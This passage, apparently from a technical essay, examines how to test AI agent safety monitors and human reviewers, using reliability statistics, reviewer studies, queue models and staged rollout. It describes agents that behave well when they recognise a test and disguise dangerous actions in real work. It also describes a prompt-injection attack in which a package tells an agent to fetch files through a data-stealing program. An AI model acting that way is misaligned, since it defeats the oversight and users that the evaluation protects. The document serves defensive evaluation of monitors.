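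Engineers in aviation and nuclear power met this problem decades ago, and two papers from 1993 set out the classic argument. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a flight system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure would be about 10 billion hours, so engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average to see one failure.

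Developers cannot necessarily shorten testing by fixing each fault they find and extrapolating from the improvement. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to an experimental program whose failure rate fell as its developers removed faults. According to the trend, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that later fixes improve a program less than earlier ones, because faults that cause frequent failures appear early and developers remove them first. In test data from a command and control system, reaching an average of 289 time units between failures took 22 times that average in testing time, and reaching an average of 1,054 took 70 times that average. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so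 a count of failure-free tests from before the fix no longer applies directly.

Monitors are easier to test than flight software in one respect, because testers can replay years of dangerous actions to a classifier in a short time. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing becomes feasible when a system rarely receives inputs but engineers can test it quickly. In their example, with a tenth of a second per test, the expected test time falls from over a million years at ten inputs a second to 16 days at one input a month. Testers still have to collect the dangerous actions first. Anthropic had only 52 real ones because an agent had to attempt something dangerous and somebody had to notice.

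Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their earlier argument and found that it still held. They rejected the fixed numerical limits that others had attributed to them, because the claims that testing can support depend on the system and on how much testing its developers can afford. Cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible, so they argue that more of the remaining doubt is about whether the test equipment works and recognises failures.

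### Starting from a prior belief

The zero-failure bound leaves out everything engineers knew before the test. Bayesian inference includes this knowledge through a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate and is then updated with the test results. Few engineers can justify a complete prior, and when the test produces no failures, an arbitrary choice of prior can determine the answer.

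*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states only a goal and the probability that the system meets it. The method then finds the least favourable prior that agrees with this statement.

Suppose a team believes with 90% probability that its monitor's miss rate is at most 0.1%, and wants 95% confidence that it is below 1%. The least favourable prior puts the 90% at exactly 0.1%, the worst rate that meets the goal. It puts the other 10% just above 1%, where a monitor would fail the requirement but be most likely to pass the tests. After n cases without a miss, the confidence is:

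0.9 × 0.999ⁿ / ( 0.9 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.99ⁿ )

This reaches 95% at 83 cases. Zhao and colleagues applied the same method to self-driving cars, where the goal was to be 100 times safer than human drivers and the requirement was to be at least as safe.

| Prior belief that the goal is met | Monitor: cases without a miss | Cars: miles without a death |
|---|---:|---:|
| 90% | 83 | 69 million |
| 10% | 569 | 476 million |
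| Bound without a prior | 299 | 275 million |

Prior belief can therefore save most of the testing or nearly double it. But it can't support a claim that the rate is below the stated goal, however many tests pass. A single failure also greatly increases the testing needed. With the 90% belief, supporting a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles takes about 190 million miles if no death occurs, but 3.9 billion miles if one does.

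A team may be too confident in its own monitor, so Zhao and colleagues want the 90% to come from a record of similar systems, such as how often systems with the same kind of proof turned out to be free of dangerous faults. A team can build such a record for simple rule-based gates. But for a classifier whose underlying model changes every few months, the 90% would be mostly a guess, so requiring the 299 cases is safer.

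A new version of the monitor raises the same difficulty. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts test results as evidence for a reliability claim only if they come from the same version of the software. Zhao and colleagues allow some evidence to carry over if the assessor can estimate the probability that the new version is no worse. By their formula, if the old monitor passed the 83 cases and the team is 99% sure that the update did not make it worse, the new version must pass another 24. If the team is only 80% sure, the new version must pass 218, more than the original 83. In that case, the team has replaced a strong belief about the monitor with a weaker one about the update, and may do better to assess the new version from scratch.

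The least favourable prior also changes with the claim. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the lowest probability that software will handle its next m inputs without a failure. For the monitor above, after 300 passes, the probability that it blocks all of the next 100 dangerous actions is at least 89%. The worst hidden miss rate for this claim is about 0.4%, compared with just above 1% for the earlier claim. Using the earlier prior would give a slightly optimistic answer, so assessors have to repeat the calculation for each claim.

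### When more passes lower confidence

These calculations assume that test results are independent. Salako and Zhao dropped that assumption by giving a 5% probability to positively correlated tests and 5% to negatively correlated ones. As more tests passed, conservative confidence rose, then levelled off, and eventually fell towards zero.

A long run of passes can lower confidence in a monitor if the test might be broken. Suppose a team assigns a 60% probability to a good monitor with a miss rate of 0.1%, 35% to a bad one with a miss rate of 5%, and 5% to a bad monitor on a broken test that records every case as a pass. The probability that the monitor is good rises to 91% after 100 passes, then falls to 82% after 1,000 and 37% after 3,000. By then even a good monitor would probably have missed something, so a broken test is the more likely explanation.

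A team can reduce this doubt by running a few dangerous cases with the monitor switched off and checking that the test records each one as a miss.

### Proof and a second layer

Proof can support claims for which no feasible number of tests would be enough. Littlewood and Strigini describe proof as evidence for a "probability of perfection", the chance that a component has no relevant fault.

Suppose a classifier misses 10% of database deletions, and a simple rule also blocks every deletion that lacks an approval. Engineers have proved the rule's logic and are 99% sure that the working rule has no fault. Even if a faulty rule failed on every deletion that the classifier missed, the probability that an unapproved deletion gets past both would be at most:

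10% × 1% = 0.1%

Multiplying is valid here if the classifier's miss rate is the same whether or not the rule has a fault. The result applies only to deletions, and the engineers' 99% has to account for the risk that the system fails to recognise a command as a deletion.

Two fallible classifiers are different. If each misses 10% of dangerous actions, multiplying gives a joint miss rate of 1%, but only if their errors are independent. In general:

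joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + ρ × √( m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂) )

where m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. With two rates of 10%, a correlation of 0.3 gives a joint miss rate of 3.7%, and a correlation of 1 gives 10%, so the second classifier adds nothing.

Correlation arises whenever some actions are hard for both. Suppose 90% of dangerous actions are obvious, and each classifier misses 2% of them. The other 10% are subtle, and each classifier misses 82% of those. Each still misses 10% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both miss:

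0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² ≈ 6.8%

This is nearly seven times the figure that multiplying gives. Two classifiers built on the same model, or trained on similar data, could easily share such blind spots.

Knight and Leveson found evidence of the same effect in ordinary software. In their experiment, as Butler and Finelli describe it, 27 separately written versions of a program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independent programs would have, and the researchers rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

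A test that finds no shared failures doesn't establish independence either. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 10,000 hours and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed independence would estimate the system's failure rate at 3 in 100 million hours, over 300 times too low.

Auto mode defends against prompt injection with two layers, a probe that scans tool results and a classifier that judges actions. Anthropic argues that the layers compound, since an attack has to get past both. Their failures should be less correlated than usual because the classifier doesn't receive the planted text. But planted text that looks like an ordinary project instruction, and asks for an action close to the user's request, could be hard for both layers to catch. Testers can run both layers on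 the same attacks and count how many get past both. The zero-failure bound then applies to the joint result without assuming that the layers fail independently.

### A different mix of cases

Failure rates also depend on the operational profile, which is how often each kind of situation occurs in real use. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Test results can predict reliability in real use only if the test cases have the same mix of situations.

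If the mix differs, testers can weight the results by type:

miss rate in use = sum over types of ( share of dangerous actions in use × miss rate for that type )

Suppose a monitor passes 299 test cases, 269 deletions and 30 data leaks. If the dangerous actions in use have the same mix, the upper bound on the monitor's miss rate is 1%. But 30 passes only show that the miss rate for data leaks is below 9.5%. If leaks make up half of the dangerous actions in use, the upper bound on the overall miss rate is about 5%.

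Weighting can't correct for a type that the test left out. It also fails if an attacker chooses the mix, because an attacker who finds the type the monitor misses most often will use only that type. In that case, the relevant figure is the miss rate for that type.

### Errors in the labels

A mislabelled case can make a monitor look worse than it is. Suppose a share e of the cases labelled dangerous are in fact harmless, and the monitor blocks harmless actions at rate f. It correctly lets most of the mislabelled cases through, but testers count each of these as a miss. The correction is:

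true miss rate = ( measured miss rate − e × (1 − f) ) / ( 1 − e )

If a monitor has a measured miss rate of 17% and a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, and 10% of the labels are wrong, its true miss rate works out to about 8%. But this calculation probably shouldn't use the false-alarm rate on ordinary actions, because people tend to mislabel borderline actions, which a monitor is more likely to block. If it blocks half of the mislabeled actions, the true miss rate is about 13%. Testers therefore need a second review of the disputed cases as well as an estimate of how many labels are wrong.

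Errors can also hide misses. If a test detects only a share d of the real misses, testers have to divide the zero-failure bound by d. With 299 passes and a test that detects 80% of misses, the bound rises from 1% to 1.25%. If the test never detects a certain kind of miss, the results provide no bound on how often that kind occurs.

### Using one test set many times

The bound of 299 cases assumes that the team tests one finished monitor once. If the team tries 20 versions that each have a miss rate of 1%, each has a 5% chance of passing. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. To limit the overall risk to 5%, the team can divide it equally among the versions, allowing each a 0.25% chance of passing. Each version must then complete 597 cases without a miss.

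That correction works if the team fixed all 20 versions in advance. But if developers keep adjusting the monitor until it passes the same set, the zero-failure bound no longer applies, and confidence intervals have the same problem. Anthropic tuned auto mode on its 52 real cases, so the interval of 9% to 30% reflects the small number of cases but not their reuse in tuning.

### Agents that recognise a test

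An agent may behave better when it recognises that it is in a test. In a live test, the share of actions that are dangerous and get past the monitor is:

share of actions that are dangerous × miss rate

If an agent attempts something dangerous in 1 of 10,000 actions during tests but in 1 of 1,000 in real use, the same monitor lets through ten times as much harm. The agent might also disguise its dangerous actions only when it believes the work is real, and the monitor would then miss a larger share of them.

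Suppose an agent completes 720 independent test runs without causing harm, but it recognises 80% of them as tests and always behaves well in those. Only 144 runs then provide evidence about its normal behaviour, and the upper bound on its rate of harm is 2% instead of 0.4%. Running more tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem, since the agent would pass those as well.

Replaying recorded actions avoids part of this difficulty, because the agent can no longer change them. The recordings need to come from real work, as in Apollo's pilot. If the monitor is also a language model, it might recognise an artificial case and judge it more strictly, so any attacks that testers insert have to look like the actions around them. A replay doesn't measure how often the agent attempts such attacks when it doesn't suspect a test.

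## Controlled studies of human review

Monitors replace manual approval and usually fall back on it, so it matters how well people review an agent's work. Researchers can test human reviewers much as they test a classifier, by showing them dangerous actions and counting how many they stop.

People do four jobs around a monitor, under very different conditions.

| Job | What the person decides | Usual conditions |
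|---|---|---|
| Approving actions | Whether this command may run now | A few seconds, in the middle of other work |
| Labelling test cases | Whether a recorded action was dangerous | Unhurried, often with a written rule |
| Auditing verdicts | Whether the monitor judged a sampled action correctly | Afterwards, often with the monitor's verdict in view |
| Granting autonomy | Whether the agent may do more without asking | Occasionally, from a track record |

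Someone who labels recorded actions accurately may still approve a bad command at the fiftieth prompt of the day, so results for one review task don't carry over to the others.

### One dangerous prompt, 1,053 testers

When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, it published an experiment on how people approve commands. It had hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with auto mode's verdicts on the same commands.

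The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed only 6 that a tester had refused.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A split of 800 to 6 is far too uneven to be due to chance. The table also shows that these testers would have added little as a second check. If a command had needed approval from both a tester and auto mode, 110 would still have run, compared with 116 under auto mode alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they were less likely to catch the commands that the classifier missed.

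The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. In ordinary work, Claude Code users refuse 3% of all permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at a similar rate, then late in a session they were only slightly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a harmless one.

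Habit is the obvious explanation for the decline, but it may not be the only one. Anthropic doesn't report whether it timed the swap at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start.

### What the experiment measured

Because the command was clearly dangerous, almost anyone who read it should have refused. The experiment therefore mainly measured whether people read their prompts, and most evidently didn't. It provides little evidence of how well people judge commands they have read.

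The testers were not risking their own code or a project they cared about, which probably made them less careful than an engineer working on a live system. However, knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful.

Anthropic developed auto mode, designed the comparison, and published it while making auto mode the default. It doesn't report how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, the 1,053 verdicts contain much less information than verdicts on 1,053 different commands would, as with the prompt-injection attacks that Trajectory Labs repeated ten times each. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused or auto mode blocked, so the comparison covers only one type of error, allowing harmful commands.

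The planted commands were all obvious dangers inserted into somebody else's task. Real overeager actions arise from what the user asked for, which makes them harder to recognise. Auto mode missed 11% of the planted commands, compared with 17% of the real overeager actions in Anthropic's earlier test.

Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is a better solution than constant prompts, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run. He worries more about prompt injection and wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on it. He also describes an attack that he doubts any version of auto mode could stop. A software package includes instructions for the agent to fetch model files before running the tests, and the program that fetches them steals the user's data. A person who saw only the fetch command would probably approve it too.

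The experiment doesn't contradict Anthropic's earlier view that careful review of every action may be safer than auto mode, because very few of the testers reviewed carefully.

### People who did look

Independent researchers have studied people who had more reason to pay attention. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the day's tasks, for example by buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

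One group approved or denied each action. In another, a language model let some actions run and sent the rest to the participant. Members of the last group wrote four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and private data.

| Design | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Person approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model sends some actions to the person | 10.0 | 53.9% |
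| Person's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The middle row matters most for a monitor that falls back on manual approval. The model had sent all seven overreaching actions to the participants, so as a monitor it missed nothing, and the participants then approved 46% of them. For a system of this kind:

end-to-end miss rate = m + (1 − m) × a

If a monitor flags every dangerous action and reviewers approve 46% of them, nearly half of the dangerous actions still run. If the monitor missed 17% of dangerous actions and the same reviewers still approved 46% of those it flagged, about 55% would run.

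Participants who saw ten prompts spent about 12 seconds on each, compared with 8 seconds for those who saw all 18, but they didn't block more. Writing rules didn't help either, because people mostly chose "ask" (114 of 140 rules), which put the decision off until the prompt appeared. They then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Yan added participants to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, and the group's lower blocking rate is statistically reliable only when compared with the group that approved everything.

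Some of these approvals were probably not mistakes. Across the groups, 84% to 100% of people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, while 21% to 48% let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Yan counts both as overreach because the task called for neither. This strict labelling rule makes reviewers look worse, as in AmPermBench. Excluding the phone call, people who saw every action still approved 32% of the overreach, and people who saw only the model's selection approved 40%.

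Programmers checking code have the same difficulty when nothing looks wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke a less obvious requirement. The programmers were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality, and they could read the code, test it and question the agent. They fixed the fault in 28 of 71 attempts at these two tasks (39%).

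Beginners fixed 17% of these faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the advanced group had only seven people. Experience with AI agents made no difference. Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

In 34 of the 43 missed cases with a valid rating, the programmer rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence ratings therefore gave little warning of a miss, and a reviewer's certainty is a poor reason to skip a second check.

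Programmers seemed to review more carefully after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent faults when the previous task had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the evidence is weak. The programmers fixed 28% of the silent faults in the first half of the session and 51% in the second half, after seeing how their first three solutions had done, though practice may account for some of the increase.

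A better interface may not be enough to make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies, of 12 people each, on an agent that uses a web browser. In one case, a participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in a shopping cart that held two. The researchers then designed an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error.

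### Automation bias in experts

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. Its size depends heavily on who takes part in the experiment. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four had experts working on tasks from their own field. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the answer, much like Anthropic's testers. Those of the nine that had experts working on realistic tasks found a much weaker effect.

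Training also seems to matter outside medicine and software. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US Military Academy at West Point were significantly less likely than the general public to follow an AI system's wrong advice when identifying objects.

However, incorrect AI output can also mislead experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists first estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample themselves and then saw an AI system's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), an incorrect AI estimate led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the share was above 25%. In another 29, the AI led them to correct a mistake. Time pressure didn't make the bias more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

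That 7% is much lower than the 86% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers approved. One likely reason is the pathologists' expertise. Another is that they had committed to an answer before they saw the machine's, whereas a permission prompt starts with the agent's proposed action.

Supervision can also work well. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised an agent on websites with manipulative designs were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of 16 tasks. But they were also less aware of it, because they had to divide their attention between the agent's plan and its actions.

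None of these experiments tested engineers on commands for systems they run themselves. How auto mode compares with careful expert review therefore remains unmeasured.

### What to put in front of people

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of Claude's plans. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. Other figures suggest that many users are tired of prompts. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 62% of users had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

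The contrast with plans suggests that people do exercise judgement on questions they have an opinion about. A plan is in plain language, comes before the work starts and concerns what the user wants. But people often reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they detect danger.

As the "make clean" example showed, the text of a command may not reveal what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had allowed all actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt didn't reveal the command's effect on the files.

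Even developers who review code carefully often check commands less closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reviewing the code may not reveal the harm such actions can cause, such as a deleted database or a leaked password.

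Reviewing plans can't replace checks on actions. "Delete the old branches" is a reasonable plan, and the damage comes later, when the agent decides which branches count as old. A sensible division is for people to approve the plan and its limits, for the monitor to check each action against them, and for people to review only irreversible actions. The prompt for such an action should describe its effect, for instance "deletes 14 remote branches, 3 of them with unmerged work". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists review of plans before execution and flags on irreversible actions among the alternatives to simple approval. None of the studies above tested the whole arrangement against a classifier.

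### Labelling and auditing

Labellers have time, and they do well when the question is narrow. For the software part of the study, three people independently labelled 120 tools by what each one does, such as deleting or spending. Yan reports that their agreement was 0.88 to 0.89 on scales where 1 is perfect. However, they worked from each tool's description, so they would all have mislabelled a tool whose description was false. Gurram's annotators had the same problem and agreed on wrong answers.

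An auditor usually sees the monitor's verdict, which invites automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested labels. They corrected fewer wrong labels when correcting them took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. An audit form that accepts "agree" with one click but requires an explanation for "disagree" will therefore overstate the monitor's accuracy. Auditors should give their own verdict before they see the monitor's, and either verdict should take the same effort to record.

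The choice of which verdicts to sample also matters. Checking every block is easy because there are few, but blocks reveal only false alarms. Misses are among the allowed actions, where they are extremely rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous and auto mode has the error rates that Anthropic published for its two stages.

| Allowed actions | Number | Dangerous ones among them | Frequency |
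|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Passed by the first stage | about 9,140 | 0.7 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Flagged by the first stage, released by the second | about 810 | 1.0 | 1 in 780 |

An auditor who samples the released actions finds about 18 times as many misses per hour as one who samples the rest. The audit still needs some random cases from the first row, or it will never find a kind of danger that the first stage always passes. To estimate the overall miss rate, the team has to weight each group by its size.

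Auditors also miss things, and a team can estimate how many by planting known errors in the sample. If the team plants 50 known misses and the auditor finds 35, the auditor's detection rate is 70%. If the auditor also finds seven real misses, the sample probably contains about ten. This estimate works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Planting something as obvious as the command in Anthropic's experiment would test only whether the auditor was paying attention.

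### Granting more autonomy

Weber and Taneja's warning about low correction rates also applies to a rule that promotes an agent after a run of approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, notes that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Late in their sessions, Anthropic's testers approved about 95% of dangerous commands. A reviewer who kept to that rate would approve ten dangerous commands in a row about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), giving the agent a perfect approval record.

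People's choices of autonomy level don't seem to follow the risk of the work very closely. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, the level varied much more between developers than between activities. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also approved more actions without close review. Those who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't, so awareness of the danger apparently isn't enough to make people review carefully. The survey relies on self-reports and can't establish causation.

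When the researchers asked what would persuade developers to grant more autonomy, over half of the answers called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. A team can test for these properties by sending a forbidden action to the gate, comparing the log with what happened and restoring a backup. Together with audited verdicts, these test results are better evidence for giving an agent more autonomy than a count of approvals.

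### How many requests reviewers can handle

Suppose a company's agents take 7,500 harmless actions an hour and the monitor sends every alarm to a person. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, reviewers would get 30 requests an hour, not counting the few alarms for real dangers. If each review takes three minutes on average, one reviewer can handle 20 an hour and two can handle 40.

Two reviewers seem to be enough, but requests arrive unevenly and some reviews take longer than others. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a design for enforcing regulations on agents while they run, uses a standard formula for the average wait:

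average wait = P / ( c × μ − λ )

Here c is the number of reviewers, μ the number of reviews each can finish in an hour, λ the number of requests an hour, and P the probability that all reviewers are busy when a request arrives. With two reviewers who can each finish 20 reviews an hour, and 30 requests an hour, P is 64%, so the average wait is 0.64 / (40 − 30) hours, or almost four minutes.

| False-alarm rate | Requests an hour | Share of capacity used | Average wait | Requests waiting over 10 minutes |
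|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3% | 22.5 | 56% | 1.4 min | 2% |
| 0.4% | 30 | 75% | 3.9 min | 12% |
| 0.5% | 37.5 | 94% | 22 min | 60% |
| 0.6% | 45 | 113% | keeps growing | keeps growing |

A rise in the false-alarm rate from 0.4% to 0.5% would hardly show in a test of the classifier, but here it makes the average wait more than five times as long. At 0.6%, the reviewers can't keep up at all. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the rule for the backlog, measured in minutes of review:

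next backlog = max( 0, backlog + new work − capacity )

Each hour adds 45 × 3 = 135 minutes of work, and the two reviewers can do 120 minutes of it, so the backlog grows by 15 minutes an hour. After an eight-hour day, the backlog is 120 minutes of work, and a new request waits an hour.

Every request therefore needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if nobody answers in time. Besanson ties the deadline to how long the action stays safe to decide or undo. In the paper's example, which interprets the EU's legal duty of human oversight, an agent may not place a purchase order of €50,000 or more until a manager approves it. If nobody answers within 600 seconds, the system denies the order. Zabolotnii's contract likewise never turns a missed review into an approval. If actions ran after a timeout, the safeguard would disappear when reviewers are busiest, and an attacker could cause this by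 flooding them with requests.

Besanson compares the deadline with the average wait, which can be misleading. At 30 requests an hour, the average wait is four minutes, well below the ten-minute deadline, but 12% of requests wait longer than ten minutes. The formula assumes that expired requests stay in the queue; if they leave it, the others wait somewhat less. For a job that can't safely stop halfway, such as a database migration, the agent should request review before it starts.

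Reviewers can also keep the queue short by reading less. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer who glances at each AI draft, estimates the chance of an error and checks the draft only if that chance is above a threshold. The threshold rises as the queue gets longer, because checking one draft delays the work behind it. If the two reviewers in the example spent 8 seconds on each request, as Yan's participants did, they could answer 900 an hour and nobody would wait.

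A short queue can mean either that there are enough reviewers or that reviewers have stopped reading the requests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and recording the age of the queue, the time spent on each request and the share of planted errors caught. When the load exceeds the maximum, the system has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers.

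## Trial running and observation in use

In every test described so far, someone chose the cases, the faults or the reviewers. To find out how a monitor performs during ordinary work, teams usually introduce it in stages, giving it more power over real agents at each stage.

| Step | What the monitor does | What the team can learn | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of old logs | Judges actions that agents took in the past | Which past actions it would have blocked | What agents would have done after a block |
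| Silent running | Judges current actions, but nothing acts on its verdicts | False alarms on current work, delays, missing inputs | What agents do after a block, and whether enforcement works |
| Limited group | Enforces its verdicts for a few users | How agents and users react to blocks | Rare harms, and how it suits other users' work |
| Wider release | Enforces its verdicts for most users | Rarer failures, and how attackers adapt | What would have happened without the monitor |

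### Replay and silent running

How closely a replay matches live use depends on the monitor. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a checker that follows fixed rules, so it gives the same verdict on each call in a finished run as it would have given live. A replay is less exact for a language-model classifier, because its verdicts vary between runs and the log may lack information the classifier would have received live, such as the state of a code repository at that moment.

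A replay also doesn't predict how many blocks users will see. *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks tool calls against a formal policy. A replay of runs without the guard found at least 33 forbidden calls that had changed stored data. With the guard on, 1,702 calls were blocked across two sets of runs. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because the first leaves out forbidden calls that changed nothing. Agents can also retry after a block, and logs of runs without the guard contain no such retries.

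Silent running, often called shadow mode, tests the monitor on current work. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor at Uber that compares requests and answers with a description of each customer-facing agent's purpose. The monitor first runs silently, and the team adds to the description any legitimate kinds of request it left out. Someone has to judge which requests are legitimate, or the monitor will end up accepting common misuse too. In *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026), administrators run new usage limits silently because a limit counts what people have already used in the current period, so it could start blocking them immediately.

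*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes one such trial in detail. The monitor checks an agent system's daily reports for fabricated content, such as an error page written up as news. In enforcing mode, its verdicts lower quality scores and alert a person, but they don't block actions. On its first silent run, the monitor flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources repeat for good reason. In enforcing mode, that false alarm would have come back every day. Wu fixed the problem the same day, and the monitor then ran silently for 26 days without flagging anything.

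Before reading the results of the silent run, Wu wrote down three conditions for switching to enforcement: no recurring false alarm could remain unfixed, quiet days had to cost almost nothing, and the monitor had to have either made one confirmed detection or completed a clean period. A monitor that never flags anything would meet all three. Wu accepts this because a quiet monitor does little damage and the operators can switch it back with one setting.

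After 26 clean days, a monitor could still have a false alarm on up to 11% of days, and the clean days provide no evidence about what it misses. In earlier tests, the monitor's fixed rules had caught none of four new kinds of fabrication. The first 12 days of enforcement also passed without a verdict, so Wu reported the share of correct alarms as undefined, not 100%. Less than two weeks later, a person reading an ordinary nightly report found two wrong source labels that the monitor had missed.

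Silent running can't show that enforcement works either. When Wu prepared the switch to enforcement, the program running the monitor had never loaded the setting that turns it on. After that was fixed, the first day's reports listed verdicts as affecting the scores, but the program was adding the verdicts too late to count. A team can catch such faults by sending the monitor a harmless test action that it must block, as guardscope does before each measurement.

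### How agents react to a block

During silent running, the monitor blocks nothing, so the team can't see whether a blocked agent would stop, ask for help, find a safer route or try again. The record also becomes less relevant after the first action the monitor would have blocked. If an agent deletes a branch and then takes ten steps that depend on the deletion, enforcement would have prevented all ten, and the agent would have taken other steps that aren't in the record.

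Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, ran the same rules silently and with enforcement on six models, using imitation tools that returned sensitive data. Enforcement reduced leaks of personal data in all six, but the share of runs with a forbidden call didn't detectably fall. They conclude that blocking doesn't deter agents. However, they count a run as unsafe from its first forbidden attempt, and the model gets no sign of enforcement until the monitor denies that attempt, so blocking could hardly have changed that share. The experiment supports using silent running to measure how often agents first try something forbidden, but it doesn't show what they do after that attempt is blocked.

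*LEANGUARD* offers some evidence on that. Without the guard, agents completed 72.7% of customer-service tasks. They completed 70.9% when the guard explained each refusal, a difference that could be due to chance, and 68.9% when it refused without giving a reason, a statistically reliable drop. The effect also varied by model, from a gain of 4.4 percentage points to a loss of 6.5. A team that changes its agent's model or the wording of refusals therefore can't rely on an earlier trial with enforcement.

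### A limited group and a way back

Auto mode reached users in stages. During the research preview in March 2026, administrators had to approve it before their teams could use it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). Anthropic warned then that the classifier might allow some risky actions and block some harmless ones, and recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. When auto mode became the default in August, Enterprise customers still had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to review the change.

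A limited trial quickly reveals common problems but will probably miss rare ones. Suppose a trial covers 1,000 sessions. If agents get stuck after the monitor blocks an action in one session out of 20, the team will see about 50 cases. If serious harm gets past the monitor in one session out of 10,000, there is a 90% chance that the trial will include no cases.

The conditions for returning to manual approval therefore can't depend only on serious harm. A team might go back if more than 2% of sessions end in the fallback, if auditors overturn more than half of the blocks they sample, or if a single action damages a production system. These numbers are only illustrations, and the team should set its own before the trial. The people who judge the results often built the monitor, which is why Wu registered the conditions in advance. Anthropic's August announcement explains how users can leave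 auto mode and how administrators can disable it, but doesn't give an error rate or type of incident that would lead Anthropic to withdraw the default.

### Anthropic's flagged sessions

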